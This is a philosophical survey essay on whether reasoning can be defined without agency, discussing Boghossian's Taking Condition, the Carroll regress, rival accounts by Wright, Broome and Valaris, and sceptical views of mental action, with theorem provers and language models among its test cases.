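# Can Reasoning Be Defined Separately from Agency?

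## What it means to define reasoning separately from agency

Reasoning is the process of getting from things already accepted to a conclusion, and agency is the capacity to act. An adult human is the usual example of both a reasoner and an agent, which makes it hard to tell whether the two are necessarily connected or just happen to occur together in humans. On some definitions, reasoning is something an agent does, so a system that is not an agent can at best imitate it. On others, reasoning is a process that could run in a person, in a part of a person such as the visual system, or in a computer program. Whether reasoning can be defined without mentioning agency is a different question from whether anything could reason without being an agent, though people often treat them as one.

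Paul Boghossian (2012) gives an example in *What is inference?*. You wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. You conclude that the streets are wet, and this affects which shoes you put on. Now suppose somebody types the same two premises into a theorem prover, a program that derives formulas from other formulas by fixed rules. The program matches "R" and "if R, then W" to one of its rules and adds "W" to its memory. You and the program reached the same conclusion from the same premises by the same valid step, but did you both reason?

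### Argument, inference and reasoning

The three sentences about the rain form an argument, which is a set of propositions, some marked as premises and one as the conclusion. An argument can exist in a closed book without anyone thinking it, whereas an inference is an event. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, calls inference a movement of thought. A more neutral wording is a single step of thought or processing from premises to a conclusion, since "thought" alone might exclude the theorem prover without justification.

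A conclusion can follow from premises without being a good inference from them. Boghossian points out that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but a person who jumped straight from the axioms to the theorem would not be reasoning well. Someone who commits a fallacy can still be reasoning, and in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019) Boghossian says he wants to know what inference is even when it is unjustified. The theorem prover's perfect record therefore does not settle whether it reasons.

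Reasoning, then, is a process that consists of one or more inferences. Authors disagree about what else it requires, and they often settle part of the question in their opening lines. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, John Broome uses the word for a mental process and limits his topic to conscious reasoning, though he is willing to believe that there is an unconscious sort. Making that limit part of a definition would exclude most of what goes on in the visual system without giving an argument.

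Philosophers also distinguish theoretical from practical reasoning. Theoretical reasoning works on beliefs. You add one, drop one, become more or less confident of one, or come to hold it on a different basis. Practical reasoning works on intentions as well. In Boghossian's example, you intend to go to Paris, you believe that if you go you will buy a ticket, and so you form the intention to buy one. This sort of practical reasoning involves agency, because anything that reasons from one intention to another already has intentions. It is harder to tell whether theoretical reasoning involves agency. You can describe the step from rain to wet streets without mentioning a goal or an action, and the choice of shoes comes afterwards.

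### Three senses of agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, agency is virtually everywhere, since any two things that affect each other can count as acting on each other. Acid, for example, acts on metal. That sense is too broad to be useful, and three stronger ones matter here.

Minimal agency means having goals and representations, and acting on the goals in light of the representations. (A representation is an inner state that stands for something, as a map stands for a place.) A cat stalking a robin has minimal agency because it wants the bird, keeps track of where it is, and moves accordingly. A stone rolling downhill reliably reaches the bottom, but it has no goal and represents nothing. The term is also used in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues on which "minimal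 agency" requires no representations, only an organism that maintains itself through its metabolism and regulates its interactions with its surroundings. Bacteria qualify on that proposal and artificial systems do not, whereas the first definition might well include a robot and exclude a bacterium.

Intentional agency is the capacity to do things intentionally, for reasons one has. Someone who turns on a light in order to read has this capacity, but a stomach digesting food does not. Philosophers disagree about whether a cat has it. Donald Davidson, an influential philosopher of action, thought that beliefs and desires require language, while other philosophers attribute them to an animal whenever that best explains its behaviour.

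Responsible agency is the kind of control over what one does that makes praise or blame for it appropriate. A driver who speeds past a school has this control, but a cat that kills a robin does not, so it makes no sense to blame the cat. Being open to assessment is not enough for responsibility. Boghossian gives the example of digestion, which can be good or bad, but for which you can be responsible only indirectly because it is not under your control.

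Much of what happens in an agent's mind is not something the agent does. Antonia Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, distinguishes mental action, which a whole person performs, from mental activity, which can go on in part of the mind. When your visual system combines a colour and a shape into the appearance of one object, you do not control the process and may not be aware of it. Philosophers call such processes subpersonal, and call a process personal when they credit it to the whole thinker. "Reasoning requires agency" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that whatever reasons must be an agent, as you are even when a process in you is subpersonal. Or it can make the much stronger claim that the reasoning must itself be an exercise of that agency.

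Whether reasoning is separate from agency depends on the sense of "agency", sometimes even within a single definition of reasoning. To test language models, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning in *Measuring AI Reasoning* as a kind of search. The system moves through a series of states, choosing each step based on the state it has reached, and halts at the first state that passes a test for having arrived at the goal. This definition is separate from responsible agency because it doesn't involve praise or blame, and it doesn't mention acting for reasons either. It is less clear whether the definition is separate from minimal agency. The test supplies something like a goal, and the states record the search's progress, which the system uses to head for that goal. If moving from one internal state to the next counts as acting, the definition includes minimal agency, even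 though the word "agent" never appears in it.

### Separate in definition, separate in extension

Two terms are separate in definition when the definition of one does not use the other, or anything that presupposes the other. They are separate in extension when something could fall under one without falling under the other. Terms can be separate in definition but not in extension. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) notes that the English word "triangle" can mean a three-sided polygon or a three-angled polygon. The phrase "three-sided polygon" does not mention angles, but every three-sided polygon must have three of them.

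Two expressions can necessarily pick out the same thing without both defining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) illustrates this with numbers, applying an idea of the philosopher Kit Fine. "The successor of 1" and "10 − 8" both necessarily pick out the number 2, but only "the successor of 1" defines it.

Defining reasoning without mentioning agents does not show that a non-agent could reason, because agency might still follow from the definition, as a triangle's angles follow from its sides. A definition can also mention agents without implying that whatever reasons is an agent, just as the definition of "orphan" mentions parents although an orphan need not be a parent. For example, someone could define reasoning as the kind of process by which agents work out what to do. This leaves open whether such a process could also run in something that is not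 an agent.

It can be hard to tell whether a definition of reasoning presupposes agency. A survey by Huang and Chang, which *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) quotes, describes reasoning as using evidence, argument and logic in some cognitive process to reach a conclusion or judgment. This description doesn't mention an agent, but it still presupposes one unless something that isn't an agent, such as a program, can use evidence and make judgments. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* concludes that the meaning of "reasoning" in such work is not clear at all, which seems fair. Lawrence and Maasch (2025) are more careful. They define reasoning as selecting and applying rules to beliefs and evidence, and goals appear only in a separate definition of a "reasoner" on the web page *What is reasoning?*. But "selecting" and "beliefs" may also presuppose an agent.

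As for how the two might be connected, there are five possibilities:

- Reasoning requires agency. Boghossian defends this for the sort of inference that matters in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief.
- Agency requires reasoning. There could then be reasoners that are not agents, but no agents that never reason.
- Each requires the other, as there is no parent without a child and no child without a parent.
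- Neither requires the other.
- Neither requires the other, but they tend to occur together, as tall people tend to be heavy.

The idea that agency requires reasoning is best supported for intentional agency. Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe, who founded the modern field, held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and they explained acting for a reason with Aristotle's practical syllogism. One premise gives the agent's goal and another gives the agent's view of how to reach it. This does not quite show that intentional agents reason, because an action may fit a syllogism that the agent never went through, and defenders of the view do not require conscious deliberation.

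In *Rational Agency*, Eric Marcus sketches a position closer to mutual dependence between reasoning and agency. He treats human belief and human action as exercises of one capacity, the power to make up one's mind on the basis of considerations. Taking something as a reason to believe or act makes it the reason for which one believes or acts. But the dependence holds only for what Marcus calls rational agency. Plants are active in growing and reproducing, and animals move themselves in pursuit of their aims, without that capacity.

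Because "agency" has several senses, more than one of the five can be true at once. For instance, reasoning might require minimal agency, while responsible agency requires reasoning. This is not circular, and much of the apparent disagreement may come from people using different senses of the word.

### The test cases and the evidence

Boghossian collects the things that people have called "inference", from the most explicit human cases down to machines, and asks whether they form one kind or only a jumble that shares a name. Most of these eight cases come from that collection:

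- A mathematician writes out a proof, checking that each line follows from earlier ones.
- An adult remembers last night's rain and concludes that the streets are wet.
- A child playing hide-and-seek sees Jill's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she is hiding behind another one.
- A piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, stops doing so for an animal that has proved harmless.
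- The human visual system produces a three-dimensional scene from the light that reaches the eyes.
- A theorem prover derives a formula from other formulas.
- A simple robot with a target and a map steers around obstacles until it reaches the target.
- A language model produces a chain of thought, which is intermediate text, and then an answer.

The evidence that counts for or against a definition depends on the definition's purpose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions observes that they serve a variety of functions. A lexicographer tries to record what people mean by a word and can get it wrong. An explication replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one made for a stated purpose. It doesn't report usage, so it can't be wrong in that way, but it can serve its purpose badly or stray so far from the everyday concept that it changes the subject. Boghossian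 acknowledges that the purpose is ours to choose when he writes, "It's up to us to say what we're interested in." He wants a concept that explains how people can be responsible for managing their beliefs, which excludes machines because we do not hold them responsible. Nwadike and colleagues want a concept that helps them find out why a language model succeeds or fails. Because their purposes differ, the two hardly disagree, and neither definition shows that the other is mistaken.

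Philosophical argument bears most directly on claims about what reasoning requires. Such claims cover every possible case, so one coherent description of reasoning without an agent is enough to refute the claim that reasoning requires agency. But it is hard to get people to agree that the case described is reasoning, because they would often use the disputed definition to decide.

A logician can prove that reasoning can be defined separately from agency by writing down exact conditions for reasoning that neither involve nor presuppose goals, actions or agents. The resulting definition may still fail to capture what anyone meant by "reasoning", and its conditions may entail agency in a way that isn't obvious.

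Experiments on living creatures provide evidence about extension, meaning which creatures reason and which are agents. A single infant or animal that clearly showed reasoning without agency, or the reverse, would be more informative than a thousand that showed both, since even a perfect correlation among the animals on Earth would not show that either ability requires the other. Experimenters also need some definition to know what to measure.

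AI systems widen the range of cases, because engineers can leave out parts that evolution has never left out, but these systems are harder to interpret. As Nwadike and colleagues stress, a model can give a correct answer by reproducing text from its training data or by following a familiar association between words, so the answer alone is weak evidence of how the model produced it.

Surveys and records of usage show what speakers apply the words "reasoning" and "agency" to, and how that has changed. If most people readily called a theorem prover a reasoner and denied that it was an agent, that would be good evidence that the everyday concept of reasoning does not include agency. It would not show that the things people call reasoning have much in common, because people sometimes group different things under one word, as English speakers did when they called whales fish.

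## The argument that reasoning is something an agent does

Boghossian gives the most developed argument that reasoning requires agency. He starts from the difference between inferring one thing from another and merely thinking one thing after another.

### Frege's description and the Taking Condition

If you remember that it rained last night and then think that the streets are wet, you may not have inferred anything, because one thought can follow another without inference. Even when the first thought causes the second, the second may not be inferred from it. Boghossian illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. You see Aline, which makes you believe that you see her. That belief makes you drop your coffee, the coffee stains your shirt, and you come to believe that your shirt is stained. Your first belief helped cause the second, but you did not infer the second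 from the first. Requiring the first belief to cause the second directly would not solve the problem, since one thought can also directly cause another by association.

Boghossian takes the missing element from a remark by Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, who described inferring as judging something because one is "cognisant of other truths" that justify it. Boghossian changes this in two ways. The thinker need only hold the premises true, because people often infer from falsehoods. The thinker also need only take the premises to support the conclusion, because nobody can be cognisant of a justification that does not exist, and so Frege's wording would rule out bad inferences. On the amended version, you infer q from p when you judge that q because you take the presumed truth of p to support q. The general requirement, which Boghossian calls the Taking Condition, is that anyone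 who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

Crispin Wright (2013) proposed another change in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*. People also infer from things they merely suppose, or even think false, as when they look for an absurd consequence of a view they reject. Wright therefore speaks of accepting a conclusion, perhaps only for the sake of argument, rather than judging it true, as Boghossian had. Boghossian's later wording allows for this.

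The Taking Condition would explain several things about inference. You can always put "so" or "therefore" before the conclusion of an inference, and it is hard to see what those words mean if you don't take your premises to support the conclusion. There is also something wrong with thinking "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference." Ulf Hlobil, who described this oddity, found it puzzling that a judgment could clash with an act, in this case the act of inferring. Boghossian answers that you draw the inference because you take the rain to support the conclusion, and when you judge the inference bad, you deny that it does.

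The condition also helps to distinguish deductive from inductive inference. If you tell a scientist that her evidence makes her conclusion likely but does not guarantee it, she need not mind. A mathematician should mind, because he took his premises to guarantee his conclusion. And it would explain why an ordinary person seems unable to infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the axioms of arithmetic, even by being reckless. Without the proof, an ordinary person cannot take the axioms to support the theorem. (Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found many more truths about numbers obvious.)

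These points make a decent case that reasoning involves taking the premises to support the conclusion, although Hlobil doubts that such taking explains the clash he described. They don't yet make a case for agency, because you might find yourself taking the rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet as passively as you find that a stick looks bent in water.

### From responsibility to action

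Boghossian connects inference with agency by asking what epistemologists need a concept of inference for. In his 2018 paper, he says the inference that matters to them has three features, which he calls basing, quality and responsibility. Basing means that when you infer from last night's rain that the streets are wet, you make the rain your reason for believing it. Quality means that other people can assess your belief as resting on a good or a bad reason. Responsibility means that they can hold you responsible for having reasoned well or badly, and think you more or less rational because of it.

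The argument then goes from responsibility to control and from control to action. Some of its steps have more support than others:

1. The inference that matters in epistemology has basing, quality and responsibility. Boghossian stipulates this, and he says so, because he wants to explain responsibility for belief.
2. You can be responsible for how you infer only if you control it, so that you could have done it differently had you thought that desirable. He argues for this mainly by contrast with digestion, which we can assess but do not blame you for.
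3. A mental process that you control in this way is a mental action. He asserts this without much argument.
4. An action has an aim, and the agent has a view about how to achieve it. He takes this from a common picture of action and does not defend it.
5. In inference, the aim is to work out what you have reason to believe, and the view is that your premises support your conclusion. If the other steps are right, this one is plausible, and it brings back the Taking Condition.

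Boghossian acknowledges that he has "indicated without proving" that only a goal-directed action could have the three features. He argues for this by elimination. If someone thinks "It rained last night" and then just finds himself thinking "The streets are wet", Boghossian sees nothing to distinguish inference from association, and nothing to hold the person responsible for. He rejects attempts by Hilary Kornblith and Mark Richard to explain reasoning without aims and takings, and he can't think of a better one. His argument therefore depends on whether he has considered all the plausible alternatives. He is more cautious in his 2019 chapter, where he says only that taking is one clear way to make reasoning count as an exercise of agency, and that no other way is obviously available.

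Boghossian had given a different reason in 2012 for thinking that some reasoning must be active. Suppose that conclusions just came to you, perhaps with a feeling that they were right. To be fully rational, he argues, you would have to ask whether to endorse them, and you could only answer by going through the reasoning knowingly. This is a good reason to think that a rational person must be able to reason actively, but it does not show that they do so every time they reason.

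Antonia Peacocke contrasts mental actions, such as intentionally adding 67 and 78 or deciding to go to the park, with things that usually just happen to you, such as feeling a tickle in your throat or forgetting to do the dishes. Boghossian's view requires even a quick inference about wet streets to be a mental action, like the addition.

His argument involves two of the stronger senses of agency. It involves responsible agency because he stipulates that a process nobody can be responsible for is not inference. It involves intentional agency because of the aim and the view about how to achieve it. His conclusion is therefore that whatever infers must be an agent, if the concept of inference is meant to explain how people can be responsible for their beliefs. Someone who wants a concept for another purpose can accept the whole argument and still say that a theorem prover reasons.

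### From explicit proofs to hide-and-seek

It is easiest to see reasoning as an action when it is slow and deliberate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes System 1 thinking, which is quick and automatic, from System 2 thinking, which takes effort and often comes with a sense of choice. Boghossian thinks that much human reasoning falls between the two, so he uses numbers in between. Boghossian describes four levels:

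- **2.0, fully explicit reasoning.** You consider something you believe and ask what else it gives you reason to believe. You take it that a certain conclusion follows, you know which principle makes it follow, and you believe the conclusion because of this. People do this when they work out a proof, but also when they question a piece of conventional wisdom.
- **1.75.** You do all of this except that you don't know which principle is at work. It just seems to you that the premises support the conclusion.
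- **1.5, quick and effortless inference.** You remember the rain and conclude at once that the streets are wet. You do not ask yourself a question or think about whether the rain supports the conclusion, though you could have done both.
- **1.25, inference in children.** Jack, the child who works out where Jill is hiding from where she left her bicycle, may not even be able to ask what follows from what.

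At levels 2.0 and 1.75 the thinker plainly has an aim and a view about how to achieve it. At level 1.5 the thinker isn't aware of either. Boghossian answers that both are still there tacitly, and he compares the rain inference to using an iPhone. You first learn explicit rules for unlocking the phone. Later you rest your finger on the button while thinking about something else, but the rules still guide you, and you try to recall them if the phone doesn't unlock.

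The comparison shows that tacit guidance is not mysterious. But the iPhone user once followed the rules explicitly, and it is less clear that anyone began reasoning by explicitly thinking that one thing supports another. Boghossian suggests that people pick up this idea when they learn to question evidence. He guesses that this happens when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, at about age three or four, though he says he does not know the research. So the case for a tacit taking in the rain inference depends heavily on his claim that nothing else could give the inference the three features.

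Boghossian's conclusions about the other cases mostly follow from his making responsibility part of the concept of reasoning. This excludes machines, since at most we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. It also excludes the visual system. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Boghossian says you are not responsible for the hard-wired processes that make the lines look unequal, but once you know about the illusion, you are responsible for not believing they are unequal.

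Excluding animals, by contrast, depends on a factual claim. Boghossian finds it hard to see how a piping plover could have done otherwise, but he offers no evidence about plovers, and the bird does adjust its broken-wing display to experience. He includes children partly because we say things to them like "you mustn't jump to conclusions like that", but adults might say this to teach children control they don't yet have. He is also reluctant to rest much on claims about the minds of children or animals, since we don't understand them very well. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to be confident that Jack infers and the plover does not.

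The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) objects that philosophers who reserve inference for reflective human reasoners are out of touch with successful scientific practice. Scientists have used the word more broadly since the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz described vision as involving unconscious inferences. Boghossian doesn't mind if psychologists use one word for both reflective reasoning and unconscious processes, as long as this doesn't hide that we hold people responsible only for the former. He also thinks that transitions sensitive to the content of mental states may be all there is to "inference" in animals, visual systems and machines. He therefore allows for a second concept that does not involve responsible agency, and disputes only whether it is adequate for epistemology.

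### The regress

The Taking Condition faces a problem that goes back to a dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise, which Lewis Carroll published in *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this, has Achilles write it down as a third premise, and still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then asks it to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and the exchange continues in the same way past a thousand steps.

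You would be in the same position if taking were an extra premise. You believe that it rained last night, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. Suppose that before drawing the conclusion you also had to believe that if both of these are true, the streets are wet. You would then have three premises, and you would need a fourth to connect them to the conclusion. Boghossian considers treating the extra belief as a background belief instead of a premise. But a belief is a premise, rather than a background belief, because you base your conclusion on it, and basing is part of what he wants to explain.

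Even if taking is not a premise, you might need an inference to reach it. You might reason that any premises of the form "p" and "if p, then q" support "q", that your premises about the rain have this form, and that they therefore support the conclusion that the streets are wet. The Taking Condition applies to this inference too, so you have to take its premises to support its conclusion. If you need an inference for that as well, you need yet another taking, and so on, so you can never start reasoning. Boghossian calls this the ingress regress.

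He also describes an egress regress, which concerns how you use a taking once you have it. You might reason that your premises support the conclusion that the streets are wet, that you accept the premises, and that you should therefore accept the conclusion. But that is another inference, which requires its own taking. You would have to apply that taking by a further inference, and so on, so you would never come to believe that the streets are wet.

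In 2012 Boghossian thought that to infer is to follow a rule, but that following a rule seems to require inference. If your rule is to answer emails immediately, you have to recognise that you have received one and conclude that you must answer it now. That conclusion is itself an inference, so it would require following another rule, and so on without end. Saying that this happens subpersonally wouldn't help because, as Wright notes, a part of the mind can't get through an infinite series any better than a person can. Boghossian saw no satisfactory solution and was inclined to treat rule-following as basic and impossible to analyse.

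By 2018 Boghossian had become more hopeful. He replies to the ingress regress that you don't infer your most basic takings. When you think about premises of the form "p" and "if p, then q", you have a vivid impression that whenever they are true, "q" must be true as well, and he calls this impression an intuition. Only intuition can supply the basic takings, but you can derive others from them.

He replies to the egress regress that a general state of mind can guide what you do without any inference. A tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This intention controls the player's strokes without the player having to reason "The ball is coming to my left, so I shall hit a backhand." In the same way, taking premises of a certain form to support a conclusion might lead you to draw it without a further inference.

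The appeal to intuition stops the regress, but it brings back a difficulty that Boghossian himself had raised. Suppose it strikes you that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet. For this intuition to justify you in drawing the conclusion, you seem to need to infer from it that your reasoning follows a valid pattern, which explains one inference by another. His 2018 paper does not fully defend intuition. The tennis reply is more convincing, because players clearly act on general intentions without reasoning about each ball. But it also raises the question of why the thinker needs a taking at all.

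### Dropping the Taking Condition

Wright presents the regress as a dilemma about what the taking state represents. If it represents something general, such as that all steps of a certain form are acceptable, the thinker has to infer that the present step has that form. If it represents only that this particular step, from the rain to the wet streets, is acceptable, then each different inference needs its own state. People can make an unlimited number of different inferences, and it is hard to see where they would get all these states unless they inferred them from something general.

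Wright sees one possible way to avoid this problem. A state might control what you do, in line with what it represents, without your having to process that content, as with Boghossian's tennis player. But if this is possible, you can take some rational steps without first approving them, and an ordinary inference could be one of them. You could go straight from the premises about the rain to the conclusion that the streets are wet. Wright concludes that there is no good reason to insist on the Taking Condition, although people do sometimes satisfy it.

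Boghossian can answer that he needs taking for another purpose, to explain why thinkers are responsible for their inferences. He could say that association is guidance without approval. The regress then matters less than it first seems to. If general states can guide people without inference, the Taking Condition is coherent, but the regress gives no reason to accept it, so that reason has to come from the argument from responsibility.

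Wright's own view, which he calls the Simple Proposal, is that you infer q from some premises when you accept the premises and move to accepting q for the reason that you accept them. Your acceptance of the premises must be your whole reason. If you came to believe in God partly because you wanted to be on the safe side, as in Pascal's Wager, you did not infer that God exists.

Wright supports this by comparing inference to ordinary action. Someone wants a beer, believes there is a six-pack in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. The desire and the belief are her reasons for going. She does not need to think they are good reasons. A child or a smart dog can act for reasons too, he says, without any concept of a reason. The person who wants a beer is also not following a rule telling her to do what will satisfy her desires. If someone consistently failed to act on her supposed beliefs and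 desires, though free to do so, it would make no sense to say she had them. Wright thinks basic rules of inference work the same way. Someone who never drew the most obvious conclusions from "if it rained, the streets are wet" would not really accept it.

Wright's Simple Proposal gives up taking but keeps agency. He calls inference a basic mental action and defines inferring as doing something for a reason, so his proposal requires intentional agency. It doesn't require responsible agency, and if the smart dog in his example can act for reasons, the dog might also infer. The Simple Proposal is therefore a counterexample to the idea that reasoning can be active only if it involves taking.

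Wright points out gaps in his proposal. People often reason "If it rained, the streets are wet; it did not rain; so the streets are not wet", which is a fallacy. A habit of making this mistake cannot be part of what it takes to have beliefs, so he still has to explain why such reasoning counts as inference. He also has no analysis of what it is to act for one reason and not another. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects the taking condition, arguing that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they get by inference, and that we can understand inference without it.

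### Other accounts of the thinker's standpoint

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks that theoretical reasoning satisfies the Taking Condition but that an account of reasoning should not start from it. One worry is that the condition is hard to extend to practical reasoning. If you intend to make an omelette, you may come to intend to break some eggs. What makes this a case of reasoning is surely not that the proposition "I will make an omelette" supports the proposition "I will break some eggs".

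Broome defines reasoning as following a rule. On his account, you follow a rule when you are disposed both to act in a certain way and to have that act seem right to you relative to the rule. If someone asks you what nine sixes are, you answer "54", and this seems right. You also recognise that you could check, for instance by subtracting 6 from 60, and that your answer might then stop seeming right. If someone asks you to pick a number at random, you might say "125", but there is nothing to check. Broome thinks an answer can seem right to you only if you are open to correcting it in this way, and that its seeming right distinguishes following a rule from merely being caused to give the answer.

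Processes that you don't control determine what seems right to you. Broome replies that such processes underlie everything people do. When you sign a letter, you don't control each movement of your fingers, but signing is still your act. You also don't need to think you have a reason to follow the rule. Someone who avoids stepping on the lines in a pavement is following a rule, even if they think it's silly.

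So Broome requires much less agency than Boghossian. His reasoner follows a rule, which is something an agent does, but does not need to have or recognise a reason for following it, or be open to blame. He says that seeming right is not a feeling and may consist in a complex disposition. A theorem prover that rechecked its steps and withdrew the ones that failed might come close to having such a disposition. But Broome also calls seeming right a "personal endorsement", which assumes there is already a thinker whose attitude it is.

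Markos Valaris argues in *What Reasoning Might Be* that Broome has not explained reasoning. If a hypnotist makes you believe that you hear trumpets whenever you believe that it is raining, you aren't reasoning. Valaris thinks you still aren't reasoning if the hypnotist separately makes the transition seem right to you, because the seeming plays no part in producing the belief. Broome can reply that you must also be disposed to change your mind if you check and get a different result. But if you change your answer to nine times six after looking at a multiplication table, you presumably do so because you reason that your answer can't be right if it differs from the table. If checking is reasoning, Broome has used reasoning to explain reasoning. His best response is probably that you can check by trying again, but Valaris doubts that getting a different answer should change your mind without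 any reasoning either.

Christopher Peacocke also distinguishes his account from Broome's, Wright's and that of Gilbert Ryle, who denied that inferring is an action. In *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency*, Peacocke (2026) accepts that a thinker who reasons deductively must take the premises to support the conclusion. He argues that a good account needs two new relations, one between the contents of thoughts and one in the psychology of mental action, and that they must be properly coordinated. In a talk five years earlier, he had described a distinctive kind of content, and an operation on it, that he said underlies all deductive inference. Because his account includes mental action, it ties deductive inference to intentional agency. It doesn't imply that a thinker must also be open to blame, or that every other kind of reasoning needs the same agency.

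In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris also keeps the Taking Condition but rejects rules. He points out that when you reason, you usually think about the world and not about your own beliefs. He describes reasoning as ruling out possibilities. For example, Alma is playing poker with Beth and has the ace of hearts, so she has already ruled out every possibility in which she doesn't hold it. She then considers whether Beth has four aces, and sees that Beth can't while she herself holds the ace of hearts. On his view, recognising this is the same thing as coming to believe that Beth doesn't have four aces. Alma takes her premise to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion in a single step, which leaves no gap where the regress could start.

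To avoid the ingress regress, Valaris says that recognising which possibilities make a statement true is a skill, like picking out Barack Obama in a crowd. An experienced chess player can see what a position allows without deriving it from the rules. Part of what needed explaining is now the skill itself, but the skill doesn't have to involve any personal-level inference. He also answers Broome's worry about omelettes by saying you recognise that your commitment to making one commits you to breaking eggs.

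The agency Valaris has in mind is what Pamela Hieronymi calls evaluative control. Your beliefs reflect your assessment of the evidence, and people can fairly criticise you as hasty or biased if you assess it badly. Valaris doesn't think you need to infer intentionally, beyond choosing which question to consider, because believing something at will would be wishful thinking. His account is close to responsible agency without intentional agency. It will satisfy Boghossian only if assessing the evidence gives you enough control to deserve the criticism.

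Marcus does not separate taking from believing either, because he thinks that taking the rain as a reason makes it your reason. He considers inferring a self-conscious act, so in believing something for a reason, you are aware of that reason without having to observe yourself. The rational agency he requires is the power to make up your mind. Like intentional agency, it involves responding to reasons you have, but forming a belief does not require a separate intention to form it. Marcus and Valaris can both call reasoning active without claiming that you steer it like a car. Boghossian needs a stronger kind of control, because he holds that you are responsible for an inference only if you could have made it differently.

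## Whether thinkers control their reasoning

Boghossian's argument depends on thinkers controlling their inferences, and several philosophers deny that they do. Their doubts start with belief. If you remembered last night's rain and someone offered you a thousand pounds to believe that the streets are dry, you might say that they are, but you couldn't come to believe it just by deciding to. Inference seems much the same, because once you accept that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, you don't seem to have any choice about what to conclude.

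### The sceptical argument

Jenkins (2018), in *How inference isn't blind*, and Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, both describe how people get from this observation to the view that reasoning is not an action, though neither accepts that view. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. You cannot believe something at will.
2. When you reason your way to a belief, you come to have the belief by making an inference.
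3. So you cannot make that inference at will.
4. A process is your action as a whole only if you can perform each of its steps at will.
5. So reasoning is not your action as a whole. At most, you set your thoughts going and wait for the result.

Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe at will, because a belief is supposed to represent how things are. If you knew that you could give yourself a "belief" whether or not it was true, you could hardly regard it as a belief. This argument is convincing, and few of the sceptic's critics dispute it. Most of them reject step 4, which sceptics do not always state.

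The argument gets its usual name from Galen Strawson's *Mental ballistics* (2003). Ballistics is the study of projectiles, which nobody steers once they have left the gun. Strawson allows that you can set your mind to a problem and bring it back when it wanders. But he thinks that "action, in thinking, really goes no further than this", and that the rest is waiting for something to come to mind. Hilary Kornblith agrees that you can direct your attention, after which your inferential mechanisms do the rest. Kearl remarks that, on this view, you control your judgments about as much as you control your digestion, which you can influence by avoiding spicy food.

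Strawson extends the view to practical reasoning. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu quotes Strawson as saying that some people experience reasoning their way to a choice as action, when it is really a "distinctively rational reflex". Strawson is denying that reasoning is an exercise of agency. The person who chooses can still be an agent, and it could still be true that only agents reason.

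David Owens holds the more moderate view that reasoning is partly active and partly passive. In *Inference as a mental act*, Hunter quotes Owens's example of someone who wonders whether John is a murderer. The person decides to think about John's bloody shirt and his absence from work, but Owens says the evidence then settles what the person believes. Withholding judgment until there was more evidence wasn't an exercise of control either, since John's pleasant manner had not been enough to remove the doubt.

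One reply is that you know what you are reasoning about without observing yourself, just as you know what you are doing on purpose. Richard Moran takes this as a sign that reasoning is an exercise of agency. But Jenkins (2021), in *The activity of reasoning*, points out that you also know without observation that you are in pain, and pain is not something you do. You may even know why you jumped when you saw a face at the window, although that jump wasn't an action. So the sceptic can accept what Moran says about self-knowledge and still deny that reasoning is an exercise of agency.

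### Ryle on reaching a conclusion

Gilbert Ryle had a different reason for denying that inferring is an action, which Hunter discusses in detail. You can spend an hour thinking about a proof, but it makes no sense to say that you drew the conclusion slowly, or that you began to deduce it and ran out of time. Ryle compared drawing a conclusion to arriving in London, solving an anagram and checkmating the king. Each has a before and an after, with no process in between, so he didn't regard drawing a conclusion as even a very quick act. Hunter takes him to mean that an inference is the onset of a state of belief. On this view, the onset of a belief is no more something you do than the onset of a headache.

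Ryle seems to be right that drawing a conclusion takes no time, but his examples don't show that it isn't an act. Checkmating the king is something a chess player does and gets credit for. Hunter adds that inferring differs from typical onsets, such as noticing something or remembering where you left your keys, because when you infer that the streets are wet, you do so in light of a reason you already have. Ryle himself may not have been fully convinced that inferring isn't an act, since elsewhere he called it a performance and an operation.

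### Running, playing the piano and looking for keys

In *Reasoning and its limits*, Jenkins argues that the sceptic's standards are too strict, because ordinary bodily actions don't meet them either. A sceptic might say, for example, that reasoning isn't an action because you don't intend each inference before you make it. But a pianist may intend to play a fast, well-practised phrase without intending to play an A with the ring finger, and a runner doesn't intend to cover each few centimetres. If agents had to intend every step of an action, neither playing the phrase nor running would be an action.

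Strawson accepts something like this consequence. According to Jenkins, Strawson thinks your active part in kicking a ball is over once you have initiated the kick. Jenkins concludes that Strawson hasn't found anything special about reasoning. That seems right, although Strawson could still be correct about both reasoning and kicking. But anyone who separates reasoning from agency this way would have to say that kicking a ball isn't fully an action, and most people would sooner reject the argument.

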